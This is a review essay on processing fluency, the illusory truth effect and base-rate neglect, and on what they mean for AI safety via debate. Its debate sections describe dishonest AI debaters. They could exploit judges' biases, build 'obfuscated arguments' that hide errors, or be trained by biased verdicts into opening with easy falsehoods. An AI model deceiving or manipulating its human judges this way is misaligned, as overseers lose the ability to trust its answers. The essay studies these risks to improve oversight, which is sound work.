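# Processing fluency, intuitive plausibility and cognitive reflection in judging whether claims are true

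## Why a false claim can seem truer than a true one

People can't check most of the claims they judge, so they rely partly on evidence and partly on cues. Psychologists have paid particular attention to two cues, how easy a claim is to process and how well it fits a first hunch. A claim that does well on both tends to seem true. A false claim can therefore seem truer than a true one when the mistake is easy to state and the truth takes some explaining. Psychologists have studied this problem with trivia statements, reasoning puzzles and rival explanations of the same event. It also matters for AI safety, because some researchers want people to oversee advanced AI systems by judging debates between them, and that plan fails if the judges keep accepting false claims because they are easier to follow.

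### A test that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill, though 99% is the tempting answer.

Maguire and Looi (2024), in *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry*, work through the same case by imagining that 100,000 people take the test. Of these, 100 have the disease, and the test catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are healthy, but the test wrongly flags 1% of them, which makes 999 people. So 1,098 people hold a positive result, and only 99 of them are ill:

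99 / (99 + 999) = 99 / 1,098 ≈ 0.09

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the same result without the imaginary crowd:

P(ill | positive) = P(ill) × P(positive | ill) / P(positive)

= (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

The 99% in the problem is the share of ill people who test positive. The patient wants to know the share of people testing positive who are ill. Healthy people so outnumber ill people that even a 1% error rate among them produces ten false positives for every true one. A second positive result would raise the probability of illness to 91%, because the calculation would start from 9% instead of 0.1% (provided the two tests err independently).

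We can call "a positive result means a 99% chance of illness" a simple falsehood, because it is short and intuitive but wrong. The correct figure, 9%, is a complex truth, because it takes several steps to explain.

Doctors make this mistake too. Psychologists call it base-rate neglect because it ignores how rare the disease is. The review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* uses as its reference point a version of the problem that Casscells and colleagues gave physicians in 1978. In 2014, Arjun Manrai and collaborators tried a similar problem at one hospital, with a test that was 95% accurate. The most common answer was 95%, but the correct answer was about 2%, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

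In a larger survey, *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023) gave 681 medical students, residents and physicians a problem about a COVID-19 test that correctly identifies 90% of infected people and 99% of healthy people. The right answer was 26%, and answers within five percentage points were accepted, but only 15% of participants came that close. About half seem to have repeated a number from the question, since about 38% of all answers were within a point of 90% and another 11% were within a point of 99%. Median confidence across all answers was 80 out of 100. Not knowing that the calculation needs the prevalence of the disease doesn't fully explain the errors. Among those who answered a separate question on this, 68% knew it, and most of them must still have got the answer wrong.

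### Fluency, plausibility and reflection

Three concepts help to take this apart, and it is easy to run them together.

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to perceive, read or understand something; its opposite is disfluency. A clearer typeface or plainer wording can raise fluency without changing the claim. Lakhlifi and colleagues gave half their participants a problem stated in percentages and the other half the same problem stated in counts of people, such as 36 out of 40 patients who have the disease. Of those given percentages, 9% solved it, compared with 21% of those given counts. Counts also leave less arithmetic to do, so this isn't a clean test of fluency, but it does show that rewording a complex truth can make it easier to reach.

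Intuitive plausibility is how likely a claim seems before any deliberate checking, and it depends on what the claim says. "A positive result means a 9% chance of illness" is as short and legible as the same sentence with 99% in it, so the two are about equally fluent, but the false 99% version sounds right and the true 9% version sounds wrong. They differ in fluency only when somebody asks for reasons. Justifying the false claim takes a single reason, that the test is right 99% of the time, while justifying the true one requires imagining a population and doing some arithmetic.

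Cognitive reflection is a person's tendency to question a tempting first answer and work out a better one. Psychologists measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a short set of problems that each have an appealing wrong answer. In the best-known problem, people must work out the price of a ball sold together with a bat. Lakhlifi and colleagues remark that the test-result problem could serve as a cognitive reflection test for clinicians. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* provides some direct support for this comparison, since people with higher CRT scores held fewer confident misconceptions about diagnostic problems of this kind. The correlation was modest, which makes sense because a person can distrust the 99% and still not know how to set up the calculation.

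Many psychologists fit fluency, plausibility and reflection into a dual-process account, which separates fast, effortless thinking from slow, effortful thinking. In this account, fluency and plausibility shape a judgment early and quickly, and reflection might correct that judgment afterwards.

### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) address a problem with training AI systems partly on human judgements of their output. This training works while people can tell good output from bad, which they often can even when they couldn't do the task themselves. For example, anyone can see whether a robot has landed a backflip. But an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find. Irving and colleagues propose having a second AI system find it.

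In the debate game, two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs did. After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

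Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so it is ahead until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks, the first has no answer, and Bali wins. The debaters leave out nearly everything they could say about either place. If both debate well, each has picked its strongest line of argument, so the outcome of one line is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

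Irving and colleagues' case for debate rests on the premise that it is harder for a debater to lie convincingly than for an opponent to expose the lie. Their example about prime numbers shows why one might believe this. Suppose a debater lies about how many primes there are below a very large number. The opponent asks how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and the opponent names that half. They keep halving until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check without having to count the primes.

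The theorem behind this treats the judge as an efficient algorithm. Shown one answer with its supporting evidence, such a judge can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two perfect debaters argue in front of it for enough turns, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and, most computer scientists believe, much harder problems, such as perfect play in a board game with a cap on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy. The algorithm in the proof makes each small check without error, and whether human judges are good enough is, as they write, an empirical matter. The paper's one formal experiment used a small image classifier as the judge, so it did not test human judges.

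In a debate about the disease test, a debater defending 9% could walk the judge through the 100,000 people, and the opponent would have to dispute one of a handful of numbers, each easy to check. The true answer should win easily, but only if the judge follows the numbers and doesn't return to the hunch. Irving and colleagues worry that the judge might return to it. They cite belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and ask whether any reply could change the mind of a judge who agrees with a false opening statement. They also doubt that a judge can always follow a long debate, even if each step can be checked by itself.

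The premise has another weakness, which would remain even if the judge were flawless. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater builds a case so tangled that the honest debater can only guess where the error lies. This failure by the honest debater needs a different remedy from a failure by the judge.

### When the verdict is also the reward

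In the training that Irving and colleagues propose, debaters learn from the judges' verdicts, so a mistaken verdict affects later debates as well as the question being judged. Suppose judges side with the 99% answer in six debates out of ten, however well the other debater explains the arithmetic. The debaters choose their own answers, so the one that opens with 99% earns more reward, and training pushes both towards opening with it. Eventually neither would argue for 9%. Random mistakes do far less harm because they affect both answers equally. The honest debater still wins more often than not, and the debaters only learn more slowly.

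Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judges' verdicts and using it for most debates. That model would learn to reproduce the judges' biases as well as their good judgment.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes language models that have already learned to debate in roughly this way. Human ratings also shape AI systems that never debate. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that the distortions psychologists have documented for decades contaminate the feedback behind today's commercial systems, and that researchers have rarely applied that literature to judgements of open-ended text. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks that are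 hard to supervise.

### The premise as a question about people

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed a way to test the premise without any AI. Language models of the time couldn't hold a serious debate, so people would play both debaters and the judge. They asked, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" Because the question is about the winning strategy, the experiment needs dishonest debaters who are good at lying. If they are bad at it, honesty will win, but the result will be little evidence about a trained system.

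Irving and Askell expected debate to improve the judgment of people who are biased but willing to adjust once someone points out the bias. They expected it to worsen the judgment of people who happily accept whatever confirms their bias, because the debaters would learn to appeal to that bias. This suggests a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it makes judgments worse. They admit that the threshold is only an intuition, that it could differ widely from question to question, and that nobody knew whether people were above or below it.

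Irving and Askell's criteria for a good debate experiment apply directly to simple falsehoods. The false answer has to be plausible, or the honest debater wins for uninteresting reasons. The debaters must know more than the judge, the judge must be able to check some facts, and the full proof should be too long to fit into the debate. The disease test doesn't meet the last criterion because one paragraph settles it, and Irving and Askell see the same problem with puzzles about gambles. A judge who gets the disease test right after a debate has therefore passed an easier test than the criteria call for.

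Irving and Askell also tried a few informal debates between experts about theoretical computer science, which they offer as illustration rather than data. In one, even the layperson who had been present throughout picked the liar, after misunderstanding the question in a way the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, where the judge could ask questions, all the judges picked the honest side.

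The problem was still a concern in 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published a research agenda. Its alignment team warns there that human judges in debate "may be systematically wrong on certain questions", because of the topic or because a debater has found a reliable way to manipulate people. *Cognitive Science*, the part of the agenda addressed to psychologists, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes. It also observes that non-experts can judge how far to trust an expert from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. That may hold among people, but crispness is closely related to fluency, and a trained debater could make either answer sound crisp.

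*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by one of the institute's researchers, sketches a partial defence. It assumes that people are wrong on at most some small fraction of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The debater who attacks a claim may overwrite the human answers on any set of questions up to that fraction, so the defender can win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors. The post acknowledges that the size of the fraction depends on which questions are counted. People might err on just 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer nearly every debate into that 1%.

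So it matters a good deal how large these human errors are, and whether they lean towards the simpler answer. Psychologists often report such results as a standardised effect size (d or g), the difference between two averages in standard deviations. At d = 0.2, the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 58% of the other group, and at d = 0.8, above about 79%.

Does the psychology predict that a simple falsehood will beat a complex truth in a debate, and does the falsehood win when people judge such debates?

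## Theories of why ease of processing is taken as a sign of truth

Psychology's predictions about how someone will judge a claim depend on why people treat ease of processing as a sign of truth. They may have learned that true statements usually feel easier to process, in which case relying on ease should work well in ordinary life and badly wherever somebody has made a falsehood easier to process than the truth. Alternatively, ease may just be pleasant, and people may believe what feels good. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with short trivia statements, and none of the explanations accounts for all of it.

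### Base rates, feelings and memory

Brashier and Marsh (2020), in *Judging Truth*, argue that people infer truth from base rates, from feelings and from consistency with what they remember.

Most everyday statements are true, and this base rate leads people to lean towards "true" before they have any particular reason to. When participants in Brashier and Marsh's experiments rated unfamiliar claims on a six-point scale, the average rating was 0.30 points on the "true" side of the middle. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert went further and proposed that people must represent a claim as true in order to understand it, and can reject it only in a second step that takes effort. In one of his experiments, participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, each followed by the label "true" or "false", and a tone sometimes interrupted them just after the label. The interruptions led participants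 to later misremember false translations as true, but not true ones as false.

The feelings people use to judge truth include mood as well as ease of processing. Claims in a readable typeface normally seem truer than claims in a hard-to-read one, but Brashier and Marsh report that this difference disappeared among people who had just watched sad film clips.

People's memory of facts, and of who made a claim and whether that person is reliable, should override a feeling of ease, but often doesn't. Reading "Deer meat is called veal" more than once makes it more believable, even to people who know the right word is venison. This is an example of the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. One model, proposed by Brashier and Marsh, is that people search memory mainly when a statement feels difficult. In the rival model, people search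 memory first and rely on ease if they find nothing. Brashier and Marsh's data favoured their model, though *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has reopened the question. If their model is right, people may never check an easy falsehood against what they know.

### Ease as information

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, sets out the feelings-as-information theory, which holds that people use their feelings as evidence much as they use facts. A statement can feel easy or difficult to read for many reasons, including the lighting, the typeface, the reader's tiredness and the quality of the argument, and people can't tell the cause from the feeling alone. They therefore explain the feeling with whatever theory the current question brings to mind. For example, they attribute ease to an earlier encounter if asked "Have you seen this before?", but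 attribute the same ease to a long display if asked how long a word stayed on the screen.

Schwarz argues that people judge whether a claim is true by considering whether it fits what they already know, whether it is internally consistent, whether evidence supports it, whether other people accept it and whether its source is credible. They can examine each of these carefully or rely on how easy the claim is to process. Relying on ease makes some sense because familiar and coherent material is easier to process, but a single feeling of ease can then shift all five judgments in the same direction.

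If this theory is right, ease should lose its influence once people trace it to something irrelevant. But Brashier and Marsh report that participants still believed repeated statements more after an explicit warning that described the illusory truth effect. A defender could reply that knowing about the effect in general doesn't tell people which statements it has affected. The theory would be much harder to defend if people correctly attributed a particular statement's ease to its typeface and still rated it truer.

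The theory must also explain why people take ease as a sign of truth rather than falsehood. One proposal is that ease feels good. *Is it all about the feeling?* describes a model in which unexpectedly easy processing triggers a brief, faint pleasure that people then use in intuitive judgments. In support of this model, facial sensors detect more activity in the smiling muscle when people read words that belong together. But pleasure can't fully explain the effect. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition also makes information seem more fake when people are asked about fakeness. Repetition also raised belief in both favourable statistics and unfavourable ones, such as a high divorce rate. The favourable ones seemed truer overall, so pleasantness may have a separate influence.

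The other proposal is that people learn from experience to associate ease with truth. In 2007 the psychologist Christian Unkelbach tested this by trying to teach people the reverse. Participants first judged statements with obvious answers, such as "A day has 24 h." For some participants, every easy-to-read statement in this phase was false and every hard-to-read one was true. They later judged obscure claims true more often when the claims were hard to read, the opposite of the usual pattern. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, conclude that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that how people interpret that ease is not automatic. They also separate ease from recollection, since a person may remember reading a claim and reason that it is probably right.

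Training can reverse the link between ease and truth, as the learning account predicts, but mixed evidence on whether the reversal carries over to other sources of ease is a minor problem for the account. Unkelbach found that people who had learned to distrust ease due to colour contrast also distrusted ease due to repetition, as would be expected if all ease feels alike. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found no such transfer from contrast to repetition, and their participants were slower to stop treating ease as a sign of truth when it came from repetition. People may not have a single feeling of ease, or they may trust some sources of it more than others.

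### Ease that comes as a surprise

Some psychologists think ease of processing affects judgment mainly when something is easier or harder to process than a person expected. Most readers, for example, don't notice that a simple sentence is easy to read until someone points it out.

The idea that surprising ease makes things feel familiar comes from a memory experiment that Bruce Whittlesea and Lisa Williams published in 1998. Participants read ordinary words, regular nonwords such as HENSION and irregular nonwords such as STOFWUS, and later had to say which items on a new list they had seen before. Ordinary words were the easiest to process. If ease alone created a sense of familiarity, participants should have falsely recognised new ordinary words most often, but they made that mistake most often with regular nonwords. People expect to read ordinary words easily, but when a nonsense word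 is easy to read, they are surprised and attribute the ease to having seen it earlier.

In *Relative Processing Fluency*, Wänke and Hansen (2015) extend this account to judgments of truth. They argue that people notice changes more readily than steady states, and that changes are more likely to be meaningful. In a 2008 experiment, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke showed participants a series of statements in high or low colour contrast, then a statement whose contrast matched or differed from the series. A high-contrast statement seemed truer than a low-contrast one only if its contrast differed from the series.

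The same reasoning applies to repetition. In the usual experiment, people read a list of statements and later rate a second list that mixes some of those statements, which are now easier to process, with new ones. *Mix me a list* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments in which some participants rated a mixed list and others rated only repeated statements. Repetition had a strong effect on belief in the mixed lists and none in the lists of repeated statements. Wänke and Hansen draw on a meta-analysis of 51 studies, in which the gap between old and new statements in the second session was larger than the rise in the old statements' own ratings since the first session. Part of the illusory truth effect therefore seems to come from new statements seeming less true when they appear with familiar ones.

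Photographs behave in a similar way. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, showed people claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", sometimes with a photo of macadamia nuts, which proves nothing either way. The effect of a photo depended on what else each person saw:

| What each participant saw | Related photo | Unrelated photo |
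|---|---|---|
| Claims with related photos, unrelated photos and no photo | More belief | No clear effect |
| Claims with one kind of photo, mixed with claims without photos | More belief | Less belief |
| Claims of one kind only | No effect | No effect |

In the first experiment, with 208 participants, the tendency to answer "true" was 0.20 standard deviations stronger for claims with a related photo than for claims without one. Newman and colleagues had also considered that people might search a photo for details that support the claim. That could explain why a picture of macadamia nuts raises belief in a claim, but not why an irrelevant picture of a trash can would lower it.

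All these results may simply reflect how people use rating scales. People who see only one kind of statement have nothing to compare it with, so they may spread their ratings over the scale as usual, regardless of how the statements feel. Wänke and Hansen's best evidence against this is an experiment in which participants had to think of arguments about voting over the internet. Participants reported the same ease whether or not they had expected the task to be easy, but the ease influenced their attitudes only when it was unexpected. This suggests that, at least for attitudes, context changes how people use the feeling of ease but not the feeling itself.

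The direct evidence on truth judgments has since weakened. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies, one preregistered, modelled on the 2008 colour-contrast experiment. The studies varied how many statements came before the switch in contrast. Neither the contrast nor a sudden change in it affected how true the statements seemed, although participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation had worked. The mixed-list results don't depend on colour and still stand. But it is now less clear that surprise explains them, and a repetition effect of equal size in mixed and unmixed lists would be direct evidence against that explanation. A judge in a debate always has two answers to compare, so the judge's situation is closer to the mixed lists.

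### Coherent memories

Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed a different explanation in 2017, the referential theory of truth. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* explains that this theory starts from the associations that the parts of a statement already have in a person's memory. For example, someone who reads that the first windmills were built in Persia may have memories of windmills and of Persia, but few that connect the two. Reading the claim once links them. On a second reading, the parts call up memories that now fit together, so the claim is easier to process and seems truer. On this theory, related knowledge can also make a claim seem truer without repetition, if the memories its parts call up already fit together.

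Brashier and Marsh describe an experiment in which Unkelbach and Rom had participants do one of three things with each statement: report which side of the screen it was on, find where a verb was missing, or relate it to their own lives. Repetition raised belief the most among those who related the statements to their own lives, even though they had thought about them the hardest. The theory explains this otherwise surprising result, since relating a statement to one's life presumably creates more links. If deeper processing had made no difference, or had protected people, that would have been evidence against the theory. Asking people to judge a claim's truth when they first read it did protect them, but only if they already had the relevant knowledge.

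This account differs from the previous ones on how much colour contrast should affect belief. Printing a statement more clearly adds nothing to memory, so contrast should matter little if people respond to coherent memories, but more if they respond to ease of any kind. The referential theory therefore fits better with Aktepe and Heck's null results, and with the finding that lessons about contrast don't carry over to repetition. But many versions of the theory still treat ease as the step between coherent memories and belief, and their proponents would have to explain why contrast doesn't change belief when it speeds up reading.

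Each account may describe part of what happens. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* fits a diffusion model, which treats a decision as noisy evidence building up until it reaches a threshold for one answer. Repetition shortened reading times and biased people towards answering "true" from the start. It also made evidence for "true" build up faster, but only when the analysis included the time people spent reading.

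### When ease is good evidence

All this leaves open whether people are wrong to trust ease. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that they usually aren't. They take from the philosopher Alvin Goldman the idea that a belief is justified if the process behind it produces true beliefs often enough, and they set the bar at more than half the time. Bayes' theorem, which gave the answer to the disease-test problem, also gives the probability that a fluent statement is true:

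P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Suppose 70% of the statements a person meets are true, and that 60% of the true ones but only 40% of the false ones feel fluent. Then a fluent statement is true 78% of the time:

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.42 / 0.54 ≈ 0.78

Most of that 78% comes from the base rate, since someone who ignored ease and believed everything would be right 70% of the time. A statement that doesn't feel fluent is still true 61% of the time in this example, so rejecting claims because they are hard to follow would usually be a mistake.

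Now suppose that only half the statements are true and that the two fluency rates are swapped, so that 40% of truths and 60% of falsehoods feel fluent:

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

A fluent statement is now more likely to be false than true. The base rate also doesn't help a judge who knows that exactly one of two debaters is right, because each has a 50% chance of being right at the start. If one answer feels easy and the other hard, the easy answer is even less likely to be true. With the same rates, and if the ease of one answer is independent of the ease of the other, it is true only 31% of the time (0.16 / 0.52).

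In their own calculation, Reber and Unkelbach assume more cautiously that repeated exposure makes truths and falsehoods equally fluent. The fluency terms then cancel, so ease adds no information, and the probability that a fluent statement is true is just the share of true statements among those the person has met. Trusting ease passes their test whenever that share is above half. In their example, people accept 60% of fluent statements, 90% of which are true. That acceptance rate is close to the 59% that Unkelbach and Stahl observed when 71 students judged statements they had read half an hour before. If people accept truths and falsehoods at the same rate, they are right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), which is above half but far below the 90% they would score by believing everything.

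A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper considered every possible statement, including those nobody has ever made. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of these is true, and a third of the true statements but only 1 in 1,000 of the false ones feel fluent. A fluent statement is then true about 25% of the time. This fails Reber and Unkelbach's test, which requires fluent statements to be true more than half the time, even though fluency has raised the probability of truth 250-fold. They reply that people only have to judge statements they have encountered. Still, the example shows that their test doesn't measure how much fluency changes the probability that a statement is true.

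Reber and Unkelbach give reasons to think that truths are more fluent in practice. The Great Pyramid has one true height and many possible false ones, so people should hear the true figure more often than any particular false one. True statements also cohere with each other, and speakers mostly say what they believe. Reber and Unkelbach name exceptions, including advertising, political campaigns and regimes that suppress the truth, and they don't extend the argument to claims a person is meeting for the first time. The pyramid argument also works only if errors are scattered, so it fails when many people make the same mistake, such as the 99% answer to the disease test. The claim that ease favours truth would be wrong if a survey showed that the falsehoods people meet feel easier to process than the truths, but there is little research of this kind.

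Five later experiments, with 712 participants in total, tested part of the argument, that true information feels easier to process. Participants found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. They also found correct sums easier to read and to listen to than incorrect ones. The effect didn't depend on how familiar the statements were. But when participants didn't know whether statements were true, the true ones felt no easier than the false ones.

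This supports the learning account, because it shows that people regularly experience ease with statements they believe, so they could learn to associate ease with truth. It gives less support to the claim that ease is good evidence of truth. When people didn't know whether a statement was true, the fluency rates for true and false statements in these experiments were about equal, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that a fluent statement is true stays close to the base rate. Other sources of ease, such as having heard the true figure more often, might still carry some information. But ease that comes from believing a statement isn't evidence that the belief is right. Someone sure that a positive test means a 99% chance of illness will probably find that sentence easier to read than the correct one. If she treats that ease as a further reason to believe it, she is using her belief as evidence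 for itself.

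## Experiments that make a statement easier to process

Most of the evidence on ease and truth comes from one experimental design, in which people encounter a statement, encounter it again later and rate how true it seems. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published the first version in 1977. As *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* recounts, they asked people to rate the truth of plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). In two more sessions, weeks apart, the same people rated a mixture of repeated and new statements. Their ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, by about as much for false statements as for true ones.

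Most later researchers have shortened this to an exposure phase and a test phase. In a typical study, participants read 60 trivia statements and rate how interesting each one is. They then judge the truth of 120 statements, half of which they have just read. Researchers rotate the statements so that each is old for some participants and new for others. The statements themselves therefore can't explain a difference in average ratings between old and new statements.

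### How large the effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They estimate that repetition raises truth ratings by g = 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44. At that size, the average rating of repeated statements is higher than about 64% of the ratings of new ones.

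Without a correction for small-study effects, the estimate would have been 0.57, according to the article's *Supplementary Information*. A small study reaches statistical significance only if it happens to find a large effect, so if researchers leave their failures unpublished, the small studies that do appear will exaggerate. Ye and colleagues found this pattern, with few small studies reporting weak or negative results. Their correction fits a line through the results:

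effect size = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)²

The standard error is large in small studies and shrinks towards zero as studies grow, so the intercept b₀ (0.37) is the effect one would expect from an extremely large study. The method treats the whole slope as bias, although small studies might also find larger effects for reasons other than bias, such as closer supervision of participants. It also becomes less accurate when studies differ a lot from each other, as these do.

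The previous meta-analysis, by Alice Dechêne and colleagues (2010), covered 51 studies and found an effect of d = 0.50 for repeated compared with new statements. The uncorrected figure from 2026 is close to that, so the lower estimate seems to come mainly from the correction rather than from a weakening of the effect since 2010. Ye and colleagues also included experiments in which participants learned that some statements were false, which lowers the average. In experiments without such information, the corrected effect is 0.43.

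Some researchers doubt that anyone can calculate a trustworthy average. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, planned a meta-analysis but first tried out their method on papers from Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis. They gave up because those papers didn't report enough to calculate effect sizes without questionable assumptions. They catalogued the research instead, and found that 49% of the studies gave no usable information about how much ratings varied, which is needed to calculate a standardised effect size. Dechêne and colleagues had filled such gaps with an estimate from the studies that did report it. Ye and colleagues also had to fill gaps, including the correlation between old and new ratings for 282 of their 366 effect sizes. They repeated the analysis with the lowest and highest plausible values,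 and the corrected estimate stayed between 0.35 and 0.44, according to the *Peer Review File* published with the article. The missing numbers therefore affect the estimate less than correcting for small studies does.

Henderson and colleagues also found that 96% of the studies that tested for an overall effect reported one. Without selective publication, a rate that high would require far more statistical power than psychology experiments usually have. But selective publication is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because a substantial effect remains after correcting for it. Better data should eventually show how large the effect is. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) describes 808,231 individual judgments by 12,249 people, from which researchers can calculate the missing quantities directly.

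The standardised figures can also exaggerate how far people's beliefs move. Researchers often calculate them from each participant's average over many statements, and averages vary less than single ratings do. In one experiment by Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber, repeated statements averaged 4.49 on a six-point scale and new ones 3.76, a difference of 0.73 points that amounts to d = 1.00.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

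In a late draft of Ye and colleagues' analysis, the true effect varied widely between experimental conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5, which is larger than the average effect. The table gives the draft's corrected estimates from the *Peer Review File*, next to those of Dechêne and colleagues where the categories match. Ye and colleagues later fixed a coding error in one of the variables and report that the pattern didn't change.

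| Condition | Effect sizes | g, 2026 draft (95% interval) | d, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants judged truth at first exposure | 78 | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) | |
| Participants did another task, such as rating interest | 213 | 0.42 (0.34 to 0.50) | |
| Participants only read or listened | 73 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.60) | |
| Trivia and similar statements | 309 | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.48) | |
| News headlines | 43 | 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34) | |
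| Sign at first exposure that the statement was false | 41 | −0.18 (−0.33 to −0.03) | |
| Sign at first exposure that the statement was true | 32 | 0.70 (0.51 to 0.88) | |
| Repetition word for word | 350 | 0.36 (0.29 to 0.44) | 0.53 |
| Repetition in other words | 16 | 0.63 (0.35 to 0.91) | 0.22 |
| Mixed list of old and new statements | 361 | 0.38 (0.30 to 0.45) | 0.51 |
| Only old or only new statements | 5 | 0.17 (−0.28 to 0.61) | −0.09 |

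Among experiments that give no hint about whether statements are true, the effect of repetition depends most on what participants do when they first read a statement. If they judge its truth then, repetition hardly affects their later ratings. The question may alert them that some statements are false, or they may remember their first answer and stick to it. This protection seems temporary, because it had disappeared in experiments with a delay of two days or more. That explains why Hasher and colleagues found an effect even though their participants judged truth in every session, as the sessions were weeks apart. A debate judge considers who is right from the opening statements on, so if the verdict follows immediately, 0.10 is probably a better guide to the effect of repetition than 0.37.

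Signs that a statement was false reversed the effect, so that repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. The reversal depends on how people learned of the falsehood. In the *Supplementary Information*, the effect was −0.90 when participants found out after the exposure phase or just before the test, and −0.21 when they knew that a particular speaker always said false things. With a simple "false" label, the effect was 0.27, not reliably different from the 0.43 without any sign. Some of these figures rest on very few results (five for the labels, seven for the delayed feedback), but they suggest that a correction works better if people have already committed to an answer, or at least thought about the statement.

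In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, general warnings that some statements would be false made no detectable difference to the effect, but in experiments by Madeline Jalbert and colleagues (2020), a warning before the first exposure did reduce it. The meta-analysis is weak evidence on this point because many articles don't reproduce their instructions. Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether participants had been warned before exposure for 162 effect sizes, and couldn't tell whether they had been warned before the test for 259.

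Two of the table's comparisons matter for debates but rest on too few results to be conclusive. A debater is more likely to rephrase a claim than to repeat it word for word, but the two meta-analyses differ on which works better, and they included only 6 and 16 results on rephrasing. The 2026 analysis also has only five results from experiments without mixed lists, too few to confirm the earlier finding that repetition works mainly by contrast with new statements.

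The effect of repetition did not differ reliably between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33). Repetition therefore does little to help or hinder people in telling truths from falsehoods if they hear both equally often, but it misleads them when they hear the falsehood more often.

### More repetitions

Hassan and Barber tested whether belief in a statement keeps increasing as it is repeated, using trivia that people didn't know but found plausible. In their second experiment, 57 people saw each statement 1, 9, 18 or 27 times while rating how interesting it was. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

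| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

A single exposure added 0.62 points, and 26 more added another 0.61. Results were similar in the first experiment, which had 51 people and up to nine exposures. Ratings rose from 3.76 to 4.27 after one exposure and to 4.69 after nine.

Hassan and Barber conclude that belief grows with the logarithm of the number of exposures. A logarithmic curve fit better than a straight line, but it seems to understate the effect of the first exposure. Their curve uses the number of exposures plus one, so belief should rise by the same amount each time that sum doubles. Going from no exposures to one doubles the sum once (from 1 to 2), and going from one to 27 doubles it almost four times (from 2 to 28), yet the two steps raised belief equally. The first exposure may affect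 belief differently from later ones.

Both experiments lost many participants. In the second, only 57 of the 151 people who agreed to take part were included in the analysis, and those who stayed for an hour of repetitive trivia may be unusual. All the statements were also true, though the participants mostly couldn't have known that.

Repetition can also backfire when someone is visibly trying to persuade. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback, whose participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition directly increased belief in the claim, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt at persuasion, which lowered belief. Debate judges know that both speakers want to persuade them, so they may react more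 like these readers than like people rating trivia.

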